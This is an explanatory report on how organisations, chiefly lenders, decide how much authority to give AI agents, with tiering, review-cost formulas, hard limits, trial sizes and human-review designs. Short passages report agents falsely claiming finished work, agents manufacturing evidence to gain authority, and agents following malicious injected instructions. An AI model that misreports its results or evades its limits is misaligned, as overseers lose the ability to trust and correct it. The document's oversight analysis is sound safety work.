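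Five factors affect how bad an error would be: how much error the task can tolerate, whether the agent can see sensitive data, whether it can reach external systems, how wide a range of actions it can take, and whether anyone can reverse those actions. An action may be hard to reverse because of its consequences. For example, a bank can delete a draft contract, but it can't simply withdraw one the customer has signed.

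Another five factors affect how likely an error is: the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task, exposure to external systems, reliance on an outside supplier, and the complexity of the whole system. External systems appear in both groups because an agent can leak data to them or disrupt them, and can pick up malicious instructions from them.

Autonomy is itself a risk factor, so an organisation has to assess each arrangement and reassess it if the system's level of authority changes. A bank might find a lending agent too risky if the agent plans its own work, but acceptable if it follows a fixed procedure and an officer approves each payment. Canada's questionnaire works more in one direction, from a description of the system to a required level of human involvement.

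IMDA's list is explicitly incomplete and has no separate factor for the number of people affected or the speed of detection, both of which matter a great deal for a lender. But IMDA also includes requiring approval for atypical cases, which a fixed set of classes can miss. Its example is a delivery route twice as long as the median. A bank could similarly refer a $3,000 application to an officer if the applicant's stated income had tripled in a month, even though the software normally decides loans of that size.

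The data protection supervisor for EU institutions also ties oversight to risk: it advises formal and fail-safe oversight for high-risk processing and accepts lighter methods for the rest (EDPS, 2026).

### How Dayos and MSD divide the work

Dayos, a business software company based in Singapore, uses an AI agent to handle its internal IT requests. Before starting to use the agent, according to IMDA's framework, the company scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then used the scores to sort the request types into three tiers.

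| Share of requests | Examples | Authority of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Resolves the request with the user, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks |
| 30% | Corrections to links between systems, failed connections | Diagnoses the fault and proposes a repair, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Software releases, security changes, changes to permissions | None |

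In the largest tier, the agent proposes a solution and the employee who asked for help confirms it or objects. This review takes little effort because the employee usually knows at once whether the problem is fixed. It would not work for loan refusals, since almost every applicant would object.

Dayos reports that it replaced its old ticketing system in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. It gives no error rates, so the case shows a workable way to divide requests but doesn't show that the boundaries are in the right places.

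Two of those boundaries look unreliable. Access requests are in the automated tier and permission changes are off limits, but granting access often means changing someone's permissions. The agent judges each request's urgency and complexity. If it also decides the request's type, a labelling error could give it authority that Dayos meant to withhold. It would be safer to give the agent an account that can't change sensitive permissions, however it labels the request.

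Dayos also justifies the fortnightly audits by saying that every action in the automated tier is reversible. But if the agent resets a password for an impostor, resetting it again doesn't undo what the impostor read or copied in the meantime, so how reversible the action is depends on how quickly staff detect the mistake.

The pharmaceutical company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, sorts whole agents into five levels of agency, based on factors such as what they may do, which data they use and how people oversee them. The level determines how much scrutiny an agent gets before MSD deploys it. Agents at the lower levels go through a quick process, those in the middle need an impact assessment, and those at higher levels may need a review of how they fit into the company's systems. MSD is also building software that checks agents' actions against company policy as they run, and will not enable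 the higher levels of autonomy until that software is in place. By default, agents that come with a supplier's software must stay within that supplier's products.

### When review is worth its cost

Once a bank has sorted its decisions, it can estimate whether having an officer review a class would save more than it costs. The calculation needs four numbers:

- p, the probability that the software's decision is wrong
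- C, the cost of a wrong decision
- r, the cost of reviewing one case
- c, the reviewer's catch rate

Without review, the expected cost of errors is pC per case. With review, the bank pays r for every case and still bears the cost of the errors the reviewer misses, so the total is r + p(1 − c)C. Review is cheaper when

r + p(1 − c)C < pC

which simplifies to

p > r / (cC).

Suppose a review costs $25, a wrong decision costs $2,000 and reviewers catch half of the errors. Reviewing every case then saves money on average if the software is wrong in more than 2.5% of cases. If reviewers caught 90% of the errors, the threshold would fall to about 1.4%. If they still caught half but a wrong decision cost $20,000, it would fall to 0.25%.

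The idea comes from pattern recognition. C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) analysed systems that can decline to classify an uncertain case, now called the reject option. Under Chow's rule, a system should decline when its probability of error exceeds a threshold set by the cost of declining relative to the cost of a mistake. If the reviewer catches every error (c = 1), the formula above becomes the same kind of rule, with a threshold of r/C, which would be 1.25% in the first example. Dividing by c accounts for reviewers who miss some errors.

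The result depends on how finely the bank has sorted its decisions. Suppose it receives 4,000 applications a day. Of these, 3,600 come from salaried customers and have an error rate of 0.5%, while 400 come from new businesses and have an error rate of 8%. The average error rate is 1.25%, below the 2.5% threshold. Reviewing every case would cost $100,000 a day and save only $50,000. Reviewing just the new businesses would cost $10,000 and save $32,000, a net gain of $22,000 a day. A bank that looked only at the average would review nobody and miss that gain.

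The formula also assumes that reviewers never replace a correct decision with a wrong one. If they did so in 1% of the cases the software got right, and each mistake also cost $2,000, the threshold in the first example would rise from 2.5% to about 4.4%. A bank therefore needs to measure the software's error rate in each class and test its own reviewers, because catch rates vary widely with the task and the design of the review.

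### Why poor review does not justify automation

A low catch rate raises the threshold. If reviewers catch only 10% of errors, review in the first example isn't worthwhile until the software is wrong 12.5% of the time. A manager could read this as permission to remove the reviewers and let the software decide.

However, the formula compares only two arrangements, and both may be bad. Suppose the software is wrong in 10% of cases, and an officer who decides each case from scratch is wrong in 4% and spends $60 worth of time on each. An error still costs $2,000.

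| Arrangement | Expected cost per case |
|---|---|
| Software decides, with no review | $200 |
| Software decides, and a reviewer catches 10% of errors | $205 |
| An officer decides from scratch | $140 |
| Software decides, and a reviewer catches 50% of errors | $125 |

Removing the poor reviewers saves $5 a case. Taking the decision away from the software saves $65, and improving the review saves $80, minus the cost of the improvement. If the bank can't yet do either, it could limit the class to cases where the software makes fewer errors. A low catch rate shows that the present safeguard isn't working, but it doesn't show whether the software is good enough to work without one.

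### What the formula leaves out

Under the formula, the organisation may accept a wrong decision if avoiding it is too expensive. But where a person has a legal right to human intervention or a hearing, the organisation has to provide it even if the error rate is far below the threshold. Some other decisions should involve a person because of what they mean to the individual. For example, an employee facing dismissal may reasonably want to put their case to someone who can be persuaded, however accurate the software is.

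Whether review is worth its cost also depends on whose losses the bank includes in C. A wrongly refused loan might cost the bank $200 in lost profit and the applicant $2,000 in higher interest elsewhere. If the bank counts only its own loss, and reviewers catch half of the errors, review is worthwhile only when the software is wrong more than 25% of the time. If it counts the applicant's loss instead, the threshold is 2.5%. Averaging losses across applicants can still mislead, since the same refusal might inconvenience one person and leave another unable to pay the rent. The bank should look separately at groups who would suffer most or for whom the software makes more errors.

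Finally, an expected cost doesn't show whether errors arrive one at a time or all together. Two systems might each make 4,000 decisions a day and average 40 errors. One makes about 40 unrelated errors every day. The other makes none for 99 days, then gets all 4,000 decisions wrong on the hundredth, at a cost of $8 million. The formula gives both the same threshold, but only the second could ruin a small lender in a day. Software and reviewer errors can also be correlated. If the software misreads a payslip and the reviewer sees only its summary, the reviewer will miss that error every time, whatever the average catch rate. Fixed limits are a better defence against this kind of failure because they work even when the bank's estimate of p is badly wrong.

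### Kinds of limit

| Limit | Example for a bank | What it contains | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | No loan above $5,000 | The size of a single mistake | Many small mistakes, or a large loan split into several |
| Volume | No more than 200 loans a day | The speed at which a fault spreads | A few very costly mistakes |
| Customer group | Only salaried customers with two years of records | Use on people unlike those in the tests | Customers whose records put them in the wrong group |
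| Permitted actions | May approve, but not refuse or change the interest rate | The kinds of harm the system can do | Misuse of a permitted action |
| Time | Authority ends after 30 days unless a manager renews it | How long an outdated permission lasts | Errors within the period, or renewal out of habit |

Each limit leaves gaps, so organisations usually need several. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong whose payroll agent appears in IMDA's framework, combines most of them. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employees' records the agent may use, which expenses it may accept and the most it may transfer in total. The credential is valid only for that month's run. Tencent, the Chinese technology company, sets a shorter time limit for its coding agent. A user's permission to edit files lasts for one session, and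 the agent must ask again in the next.

IMDA adds a rule of thumb that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. Under this rule, a loan officer with a $50,000 lending limit could let software approve loans only up to $50,000. Without it, staff could get around their own limits by delegating to software.

### Limits in software and limits in instructions

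A bank can limit an agent to approving loans of $5,000 or less by writing "never approve a loan above $5,000" in its instructions, or by programming the payment system to reject larger loans. The instruction is quick to add and change, but the agent may fail to apply it or may bypass it. The payment system will reject a $6,000 loan even if the agent approves it after misreading the amount or receiving a deceptive message.

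IMDA generally recommends limits enforced by software, especially for high-risk actions. If an agent should only read a database, the bank can withhold write access. If an agent must check a customer's identity before it makes an offer, the bank can design the process so that the offer stage doesn't open until the check is complete. A limit in a shared system also applies to every user, whereas written instructions tend to differ from one user to another.

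Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, takes this further and proposes that every action an agent takes on its own should carry an authorisation that a separate component has verified. The agent may propose a price change, for example, but can't authorise it. The book is conceptual and reports no test results. Its guarantee also holds only if this check covers every route by which the agent can act, a condition that a bank could easily fail to meet. A $5,000 limit in the main payment system won't prevent larger payments if the agent can also make them through an older system that has no limit.

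Some limits are hard to express as fixed rules. A bank can program "no more than $5,000", but not "refer anyone who seems confused about what they are signing". IMDA accepts that another AI model may be the most effective safeguard where a risk takes many forms, as harmful content does. It recommends adding closer monitoring or human review where a limit is less reliable.

### Capping the total

Even if every loan stays within a $5,000 cap, 1,000 loans could put $5 million at risk in a day. To contain that loss, the bank also needs to cap the total amount outstanding in loans that nobody has checked.

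A bank can set a limit on automated lending by working backwards from the loss it is prepared to bear. Suppose it could absorb a loss of $200,000 from an unnoticed fault, and expects to lose 80% of the money on a bad loan. It should then let the software lend no more than $250,000 before someone checks its work. At $5,000 a loan, the software would have to stop after 50 loans, even if they all looked sound.

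The total should fall only when an auditor has checked the loans. If it reset to zero every midnight, the software could lend another $250,000 each day, and a fault that took 90 days to appear as missed payments could affect $22.5 million of lending. The audit also has to be able to find the fault, for example by comparing payslips with the incomes the software recorded. Checking only for missed payments would not reveal a problem with a loan made that morning.

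This protection slows the bank down. To make 1,000 loans a day of $5,000 each under that cap, auditors would have to clear 20 batches of 50. The bank could hire more auditors, make smaller loans or decide that it can bear a larger loss. Whichever it chooses, a manager has to state in advance how much the bank is willing to lose to an undetected fault.

The cap must also cover everything that draws on the same money. If two agents have separate caps of $250,000 each, the bank has $500,000 at risk. If the software treats each application separately, a customer can borrow $12,000 as three loans of $4,000, so the bank also needs a cap on each customer's total borrowing.

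Terminal 3's payroll ceiling is a total cap of this kind, set at the sum of base salaries plus a margin. Its systems block any transfer above the ceiling before money leaves the account, but the ceiling can't detect errors that cancel out. If the agent overpaid one employee by $3,000 and underpaid another by the same amount, the total would still be right. Finding that error requires checking each employee's pay.

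An organisation also has to decide what happens to cases that arrive after the software reaches its cap. IMDA recommends that systems deny an agent's action by default when, for example, the people who should approve it are unreachable. For a loan, this should mean that the software can't complete the decision and the application becomes a referral, not that the applicant is refused. Otherwise, a cap meant to limit harm would cause a batch of wrong refusals each time the software reached it.

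Refusals need a separate cap because they put none of the bank's money at risk, so a limit on lending doesn't restrict them. The bank could stop the software from issuing more than 50 refusals until an officer has examined a sample of them. The payslip fault wrongly refused 200 seasonal workers a day. With this cap, the officer would have a chance to find the fault before it harmed more than 50 people.

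## How much evidence justifies more authority, and when to withdraw it

A cap limits the harm software can do while the bank knows little about it. To raise the cap, or to let the software decide a new class of loan, the bank needs evidence, which it can collect in four stages: tests on past cases, shadow running (the software processes live applications while officers still decide them), a limited release and a wider release. Bank supervisors already expect lenders to validate their models, but the same stages also suit an insurer or an employer.

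### What each stage can show

Tests on past cases are quick and put no customer at risk. The bank can run the software on 20,000 old applications in an afternoon and include every unusual one in its archive. The applications should be more recent than those used to build the system, since otherwise the software may only be reproducing answers from its development data. Old files also contain the officers' mistakes, so if the bank treats every past decision as correct, software that copies those mistakes will score well.

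Shadow running also tests the software on current applicants, missing documents and system faults. If the software and the officers disagree on 200 of a day's 4,000 applications, someone independent has to judge which decision was right in each case. That person should also check a sample of the 3,800 agreements, because the officer and the software may have made the same mistake, such as misreading a payslip.

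Neither stage shows what happens when the software acts. An agent that chose the right amount every time in shadow mode might still pay that amount twice once connected to the bank's payment system. Under the rules in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, evidence that a system analyses well does not count as evidence that it can act alone, and results from a test environment apply only to that environment. More realistic tests help, but they can create the risk the bank is trying to avoid. IMDA's *Response to Consultation*, a comment on draft guidance for financial institutions, advises them to weigh realism against the danger of giving agents real tools too early.

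In a limited release, the software's decisions take effect for only some cases. IMDA suggests widening the release by user group, by the tools an agent can use or by level of risk. A bank that starts with its safest customers limits its losses but learns little about the others. Within a class of customers, it could instead send a random 5% of applications to the software and the rest to officers. The two groups would be alike, so any lasting difference in errors or complaints would probably come from the software.

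A wider release tests the system at full volume and produces enough cases to reveal rarer errors. But once officers stop deciding these applications, the bank can no longer tell how well they would have done. It can keep comparing officers with the system by leaving a few percent of the applications to them. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that share work with AI, recommends regular periods of human-only work because people who stop doing a task gradually lose the ability to check it.

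The bank should not move to the next stage until errors from the current one have had time to appear. An auditor can spot a misread income the same day, but a bad loan may take months to show. Four weeks of clean audits are therefore good evidence that the system reads payslips correctly, but almost no evidence that it judges borrowers well.

### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose the bank wants to show that its software misreads an applicant's income in fewer than 1% of applications. If the true failure rate is e, the chance of getting one application right is 1 − e, and the chance of getting N independent applications right in a row is (1 − e)^N. The bank wants a clean record to be unlikely, with a chance of 5% or less, if the true rate is e or higher:

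(1 − e)^N ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives the number of cases:

N ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − e)

For a 1% failure rate, N is 299. One failure in the trial raises N to 473, because the bank then needs enough cases that one failure or none would be unlikely if the true failure rate were 1%.

| Failure rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
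| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2.5% | 119 | 188 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

As a rough guide, N cases without a failure rule out failure rates above 3/N, so small trials prove very little. A manager who watches the software handle ten applications without a failure has not ruled out a failure rate of 25.9%.

The break-even point for human review determines which row the bank needs. In the earlier example, review cost more than it saved once the software was wrong in fewer than 2.5% of cases. The bank can establish that the error rate is below this threshold with 119 cases without an error. When a wrong decision cost ten times as much, the threshold fell to 0.25%, and the bank would need 1,197 such cases.

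A good system can fail these tests by bad luck. Software with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without an error. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%, which rises to 92% if the bank plans for 473 cases and allows one failure. But the bank has to choose the plan in advance. If it runs 299 cases, sees one failure and only then extends the trial to 473, a system with a 1% failure rate has about a 7.6% chance of passing, instead of 5%. Repeated extensions would raise the chance of approving a bad system even further.

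The bank also has to decide what counts as a clean case. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes trials in which one model submitted work every time, but an independent check found that it had solved only 44% of the tasks. An agent's report that it has finished is therefore poor evidence that it succeeded. The bank should also exclude cases that a person rescued. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that, in OpenAI's data, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Those successes are evidence of how well the agent works with a person, but they don't show whether it can work alone.

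Checkers miss errors too. If auditors catch only half of the misread incomes, a true rate of 1% looks like 0.5%, and the bank needs 598 apparently clean cases instead of 299.

A default is harder to classify, because a sound loan can still go bad. If the software gives 1,000 borrowers a 3% chance of default each, about 30 should default, though chance could easily produce any number from 20 to 40. Sixty defaults would show that the estimates were too low, but any one of those loans might still have been a reasonable decision. The zero-failure arithmetic suits clear errors, such as a misread income or a payment to the wrong account.

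### Averages that hide weak spots

A low overall failure rate can hide a kind of case the software often gets wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 AI models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions formed 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

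The five best models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try. From the repeated answers, Kelly and colleagues calculated how often a model would answer all four variants in a family correctly four times each, for a total of 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 85.8% on that measure. Small differences between models also became large. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on whole families.

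Averaged across models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest came from questions that it got right on some tries and wrong on others. A bank that runs each past case once will miss many of the intermittent errors, so it should run some cases repeatedly. It will find the consistent errors only if its test set includes the cases that trigger them.

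Misreading images caused 73% of the wrong answers. Gemini 4 Carbon answered every question correctly in 97.5% of the mathematical and algorithmic question families, but in only 69.9% of those that tested vision. A lender should therefore test photographed payslips separately from typed forms, and may need to give the system a different level of authority for each. The percentages don't apply to ordinary work, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed.

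OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides evidence from real tasks that OpenAI's own researchers gave to coding agents. The agents succeeded without help in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). A company that granted authority to "coding agents" as a single class would give them the same permission for both kinds of task.

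Changes in the average can also mislead. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks it rose from 13% to 35%. But The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) points out that researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of one kind of task and 25% of another. If a team delegates equal numbers of each, the average is 52%. If it shifts to 80% of the first kind and 20% of the second, the average rises to 68% even though the agents have not improved. Before widening authority because the average has risen, an organisation should check that success has risen within each decision class.

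### Cases that count for less than they seem

The formula treats every case as a separate test, but similar cases tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose 3,000 applicants work for 30 employers, 100 at each, and every employer has its own payslip layout. If the software misreads a layout, it will probably misread it for most of that employer's staff. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. With m = 100, the 3,000 applications provide as much evidence as 30 independent ones if ρ = 1, and about 275 if ρ = 0.1, which is still too few to rule out a 1% failure rate.

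A second AI model may add less independent evidence than the bank expects. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models from three competing companies, and 15 failed the same variant of one question about spatial relationships. If the bank uses one model to check another, it should measure how often both make the same mistake.

Evidence also becomes outdated. *From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of change. In data drift, the inputs change, as when the bank advertises to students and starts to receive applications unlike those in its trial. In concept drift, the same inputs predict different outcomes, as when a steady salary from a local factory stops predicting repayment because the factory is about to close. The bank can detect data drift on the day it starts by comparing new applicants with earlier ones, but it may not detect concept drift until borrowers miss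 payments.

A supplier can also replace the model, and even a change of settings can matter. Kelly and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 67.6% of question families entirely right at its highest reasoning effort, but 35.3% at a low level. If a bank turned this setting down to save money, its earlier results would describe a much more reliable system than the one serving its customers. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* doesn't allow expired or inapplicable evidence to justify a promotion. To apply that rule, the bank has to record the model version, settings, data sources and customer group with every test result. After a change, it can rerun the past cases overnight and briefly run the new version in shadow mode before letting it decide again.

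Testing many decision classes at once raises the chance that at least one passes by luck. If a bank tests 20 classes, and the software's true failure rate is exactly 1% in all of them, each class has about a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. To keep that overall chance at 5%, the bank needs 597 clean cases in each class instead of 299. Pooling the classes would be quicker but would hide the weak ones. Jarmak's scheme widens authority one step at a time within each class of action and does not count evidence from one class toward another.

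### Errors over many steps

An agent that handles a whole application might take 20 steps, from requesting documents to sending the contract. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all n steps succeed with probability p^n. In Alenezi's example, a 95% success rate per step gives only a 0.95^20 ≈ 0.36 chance of completing 20 steps without an error. For 95% of applications to go through correctly, each step would have to succeed about 99.74% of the time.

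When errors are correlated, the share of cases completed without error is usually higher than p^n, because errors that bunch together in a few cases leave more of the others error-free. Alenezi assumes the opposite and treats p^n as an upper bound because real errors are often correlated. In tests by Kelly and colleagues, Gemini 4 Carbon got 80.5% of question families entirely right, whereas independent errors would have given 77.4%. A later step can also catch an earlier mistake, as when the payment system rejects a wrong account number. The true figure can still fall below p^n if steps become harder as a case goes on, so the bank has to measure it.

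The most direct approach is to test the entire process, as IMDA recommends for agents. To show that at least 95% of applications go through correctly, the bank needs 59 clean runs from start to finish. Testing the 20 steps separately would require about 1,169 clean trials of each to show the same thing. Separate tests are still useful for finding which step fails.

### Refused loans and detained defendants

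A bank learns whether someone would repay a loan only if it grants the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if it releases the defendant. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The outcomes needed to judge a decision exist only for some cases, and earlier decisions determined which ones.

Suppose officers approve 700 of 1,000 applicants, and 28 of the 700 default. When run in shadow mode, the software also approves 700, but not quite the same people.

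| Applicants | Number | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by both | 600 | 12 |
| Approved only by officers | 100 | 16 |
| Approved only by the software | 100 | Unknown |

The software would have avoided 16 of the officers' 28 bad loans, but it would also have approved 100 people the officers refused, and nobody knows how many of them would have defaulted. The software's total would be 22 bad loans if ten of them defaulted and 42 if 30 did. The officers may have refused these people for reasons that weren't recorded in the database, such as an applicant's inability to explain what the money was for.

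Similarly, in bail cases, software may recommend releasing a defendant whom the judge detained, but no record can show whether that person would have returned to court. If an analyst mistakenly counts everyone who committed no offence while in jail as safe to release, the software's wrong predictions can look right.

The problem continues after software takes over, because no one can see whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid. If developers retrain it only on the loans it granted, it may keep refusing a group of good borrowers indefinitely.

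A bank can learn some of the missing outcomes by lending small amounts to a random sample of people it would otherwise refuse. It might lend $1,000 each to 200 of them. If 20% defaulted and the bank lost 80% of each bad loan, the experiment would cost $32,000, minus any interest the other borrowers paid. But people may repay $1,000 more reliably than $15,000, so the results might not apply to larger loans. A court could hardly run a similar experiment by releasing a random sample of the defendants it would otherwise detain.

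Analysts can also test software by using differences in leniency between decision-makers. If a court assigns cases to judges at random, the judges see similar defendants. Say a lenient judge releases 90% and a strict one 80%. Analysts can take the people whom the lenient judge released and have the software choose which of them to detain, until only 80% of the original group would be released. They then compare how many of the remaining defendants missed court with how many of those released by the strict judge did. A bank can do the same with loan officers. The method can't test the software's decisions about people whom even the most lenient decision-maker turned down.

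Some refused applicants borrow from another lender, and a credit agency may know whether they repaid. But the other lender may have charged a different rate, and there is still no data on applicants who found no loan anywhere. Where no outcome is available, the bank can at least calculate how many defaults would change its conclusion. In the example above, the software does worse than the officers if more than 16 of the 100 unknown borrowers default. If that seems plausible, shadow running alone doesn't justify letting the software approve them.

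### Written rules for promotion and withdrawal

Organisations under pressure to save time tend to delegate more and more. A written rule, agreed before a trial starts, makes a bad result harder to explain away. Several recent proposals set out such rules, mostly for AI agents in office work or software development.

*HAIF* has four tiers. People do the work with AI assistance at Tier 1, review all of the AI's output at Tier 2, check a sample of it at Tier 3 and audit it periodically at Tier 4. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) propose separate levels for each skill, from observing to acting alone. *Soei* (2026) sets levels for coding agents, and *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) does so for personal assistants.

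| Proposal | How a system gains authority | How it loses authority |
|---|---|---|
| *HAIF* | Three, five or eight review cycles, depending on the tier, with few errors, no critical ones and enough reviewers for the next tier | At once after a critical error, two cycles with too many errors, or a shortage of reviewers |
| Weber and Taneja | A low and falling rate of human corrections, plus a person's recorded approval | Automatically, if corrections rise too far or the cases become too unfamiliar |
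| *Soei* | Required scores on a fixed set of tests for that class of task | Automatically, if repeated tests or live results cross a threshold |
| *Incentive-Responsive Agents* | Verified performance over a minimum number of review cycles | Automatically after a verified incident or a lasting fall in reputation |

In all four, authority is easier to lose than to gain. That is usually sensible, because a needless demotion causes delay while a late one lets errors continue. Under *HAIF*, any team member can trigger a demotion without formal approval.

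The weakest part of these rules is how they measure evidence. *HAIF* counts cycles, but the strength of the evidence depends on the number of cases checked. Suppose a team handles ten cases in each two-week cycle and checks 20% of them, the starting rate that *HAIF* suggests for Tier 3. After eight clean cycles, the team may promote the system to Tier 4. The team will have checked only 16 cases by then, so it cannot rule out failure rates of up to 17%, apart from any errors that automated checks would have caught. *HAIF* describes its thresholds as informed estimates that still need testing. A bank could keep the cycles as a minimum period and also require a minimum number of checked cases.

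Weber and Taneja require the correction rate to be below a threshold and also lower than it was three periods earlier. Read literally, this blocks a system that has never needed corrections, because its rate can't fall below zero. The threshold alone would be enough. They also warn that corrections may be rare because reviewers have stopped looking, and recommend planting known errors to check for this.

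The pilot did not test the rules for promotion and demotion. It used 40 to 60 prompts in each condition and had one AI model score another's answers on six qualities. When the topic of the requests changed, the average score fell from 0.957 to 0.930, and a different way of generating answers restored it to 0.957. This suggests that such a system can detect and respond to some declines in quality, but it doesn't show whether skills that pass the promotion test go on to perform well, or whether automatic demotion comes soon enough to prevent harm.

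A bank can calculate how a stricter trigger for demotion trades more false alarms for faster detection. Suppose auditors check 50 loans a day and the software normally makes errors in 0.5% of them. If one error triggers demotion, the software will lose its authority on 22% of normal days. If the bank waits for two errors in a day's batch, false alarms fall to about 2.6% of days. If the true error rate then jumps to 5%, the two-error rule has a 72% chance of catching it on the first day and a 92% chance within two days. That delay may be acceptable for minor errors, but a single payment to a sanctioned person should be enough for demotion.

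A system close to the threshold could gain and lose authority every few days. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* suggests a waiting period after a demotion, or separate thresholds for promotion and demotion. Weber and Taneja require a demoted system to meet every promotion condition again and get new approval from a person. After a repair, the bank should restart its count for whatever the repair affected.

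Demotion also needs people to take over the work. Under *HAIF*, a shortage of reviewers triggers demotion, but moving from a 20% sample to full review multiplies their work by five. A bank then has to take in fewer applications or let them wait. If it can do neither, managers will be tempted to ignore the trigger, so before granting the authority, the bank should find out how many cases its officers can review.

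### Failures too rare to count

Some severe failures are so rare that no practical trial could rule them out. To rule out a rate of one disaster per million decisions, a bank would need almost three million decisions without one. At 4,000 decisions a day, that would take about two years, and the supplier would probably replace the model before then.

Gathering enough evidence is even harder for large, infrequent decisions. After N clean cases, the bank can rule out an expected loss of more than about 3C/N per decision, where C is the cost of a failure. If a failed $5,000 loan costs $4,000, then 299 clean cases lower that limit to $40 a loan. If a failed $200,000 business loan costs $160,000, the bank needs about 12,000 clean cases to reach the same limit. At five such loans a week, that would take 46 years.

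People have never met this standard either. No loan officer has a record of three million clean decisions, and banks still let officers lend. The comparison is fair for any single decision, but a rare software fault can affect every similar case on the same day, so the bank has more reason to limit the damage from software in advance.

Permanent limits are one safeguard against bad evidence. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) lets an agent earn authority only up to a fixed ceiling, which the agent cannot exceed even if the evidence is wrong or the agent has manufactured it. Jarmak likewise keeps a minimum set of actions that always need approval, and *HAIF* closes some high-stakes work to AI altogether. Expiry dates offer weaker protection, since an agent can regain authority by repeating the behaviour that earned it. With a ceiling, however, the bank gives up any benefit from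 granting more authority, even if the software would have handled those cases well.

Reversibility helps only if somebody notices the failure in time, and the rarest failures are often the ones that nobody thought to check for.

Expanding the software's authority in stages reveals common faults while few decisions are at stake. A bank might let the software make 50 loans, then 100, 200 and 400, with an audit after each batch. A fault that affects one loan in 50 would almost certainly appear during those 750 loans, and probably in the first 50. A fault that affects one in 10,000 would have only a 7% chance of appearing. The bank can also create rare events deliberately, for example by submitting forged payslips or cutting the connection in the middle of a payment. These tests show how the software handles the events that testers thought of, but not how often such events will happen or what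 else might go wrong.

Where a loss could ruin the bank, the bank has to base the ceiling on the software's authority on what it can afford to lose. A trial can justify more authority below that ceiling, but even 100,000 clean decisions on $5,000 loans would not justify letting the software lend $200,000 to a new business.

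## Designing human review and checking that it works

Below that ceiling, the bank still has to decide which of the software's decisions a person will check, when they will check them, and how much power they will have to change them. Suppose the software makes 10,000 decisions and gets 1% of them wrong. Reviewers spend six minutes on each case, catch half of the errors and replace 2% of the correct decisions with wrong ones. The table compares six designs under these assumptions.

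| Design | Reviewers' time | Errors corrected, out of 100 | Correct decisions overturned | Delay | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every decision | 1,000 hours | 50 | 198 | Every case waits for a reviewer | Reviewers confirm without reading |
| The software refers the 500 cases it is least sure of | 50 hours | 30 | 9 | Only referred cases wait | Confident errors never reach a reviewer |
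| A person may veto a decision within a time window | 50 hours | 2 or 3 | 10 | Every case waits for the window to close | The deadline passes before anyone looks |
| Auditors check a random 500 afterwards | 50 hours | 2 or 3, after they take effect | 10 | None | Nobody acts on the findings |
| A second person decides every case independently | About 2,600 hours | 86 | 40 | Every case waits for both decisions | The second person sees the first answer |
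| People affected can appeal | 58 hours | 16 | 2 | None at first, then days or weeks for those who appeal | People with good grounds don't appeal |

Some rows need further assumptions. The 500 referred cases contain 60 of the 100 errors, but the officers with a veto and the auditors open 500 cases without knowing which are risky. The second person spends 15 minutes on each case and is wrong in 4% of them, and a third person settles disagreements correctly 90% of the time. For appeals, the 100 errors are all wrong refusals among 2,000 refusals. We assume that 20% of the wrongly refused applicants and 5% of the other refused applicants appeal, and that reviewers spend 30 minutes on each appeal and correct 80% of the errors they see.

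Referral makes the best use of reviewers' time because it sends them the cases where they are most likely to find an error. But it depends on how well the software flags the cases it is likely to get wrong, which overall accuracy doesn't measure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points without human review. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. For 10,000 cases at six minutes each, that is a difference of 96 hours of review.

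*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes conformal prediction, a formal way to decide which cases to refer to a person. The software returns a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The software decides if the set has one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. The probability holds on average, so the software will still sometimes return a single wrong answer.

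To find such confident errors, the bank has to review some cases the software didn't refer. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for the US food assistance programme. If the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to the payment error target, and adding ordinary review raised that to 25. If the AI flagged every error it could detect, the figures were 21 and 27. Ordinary review still helped because the AI couldn't detect some types of error.

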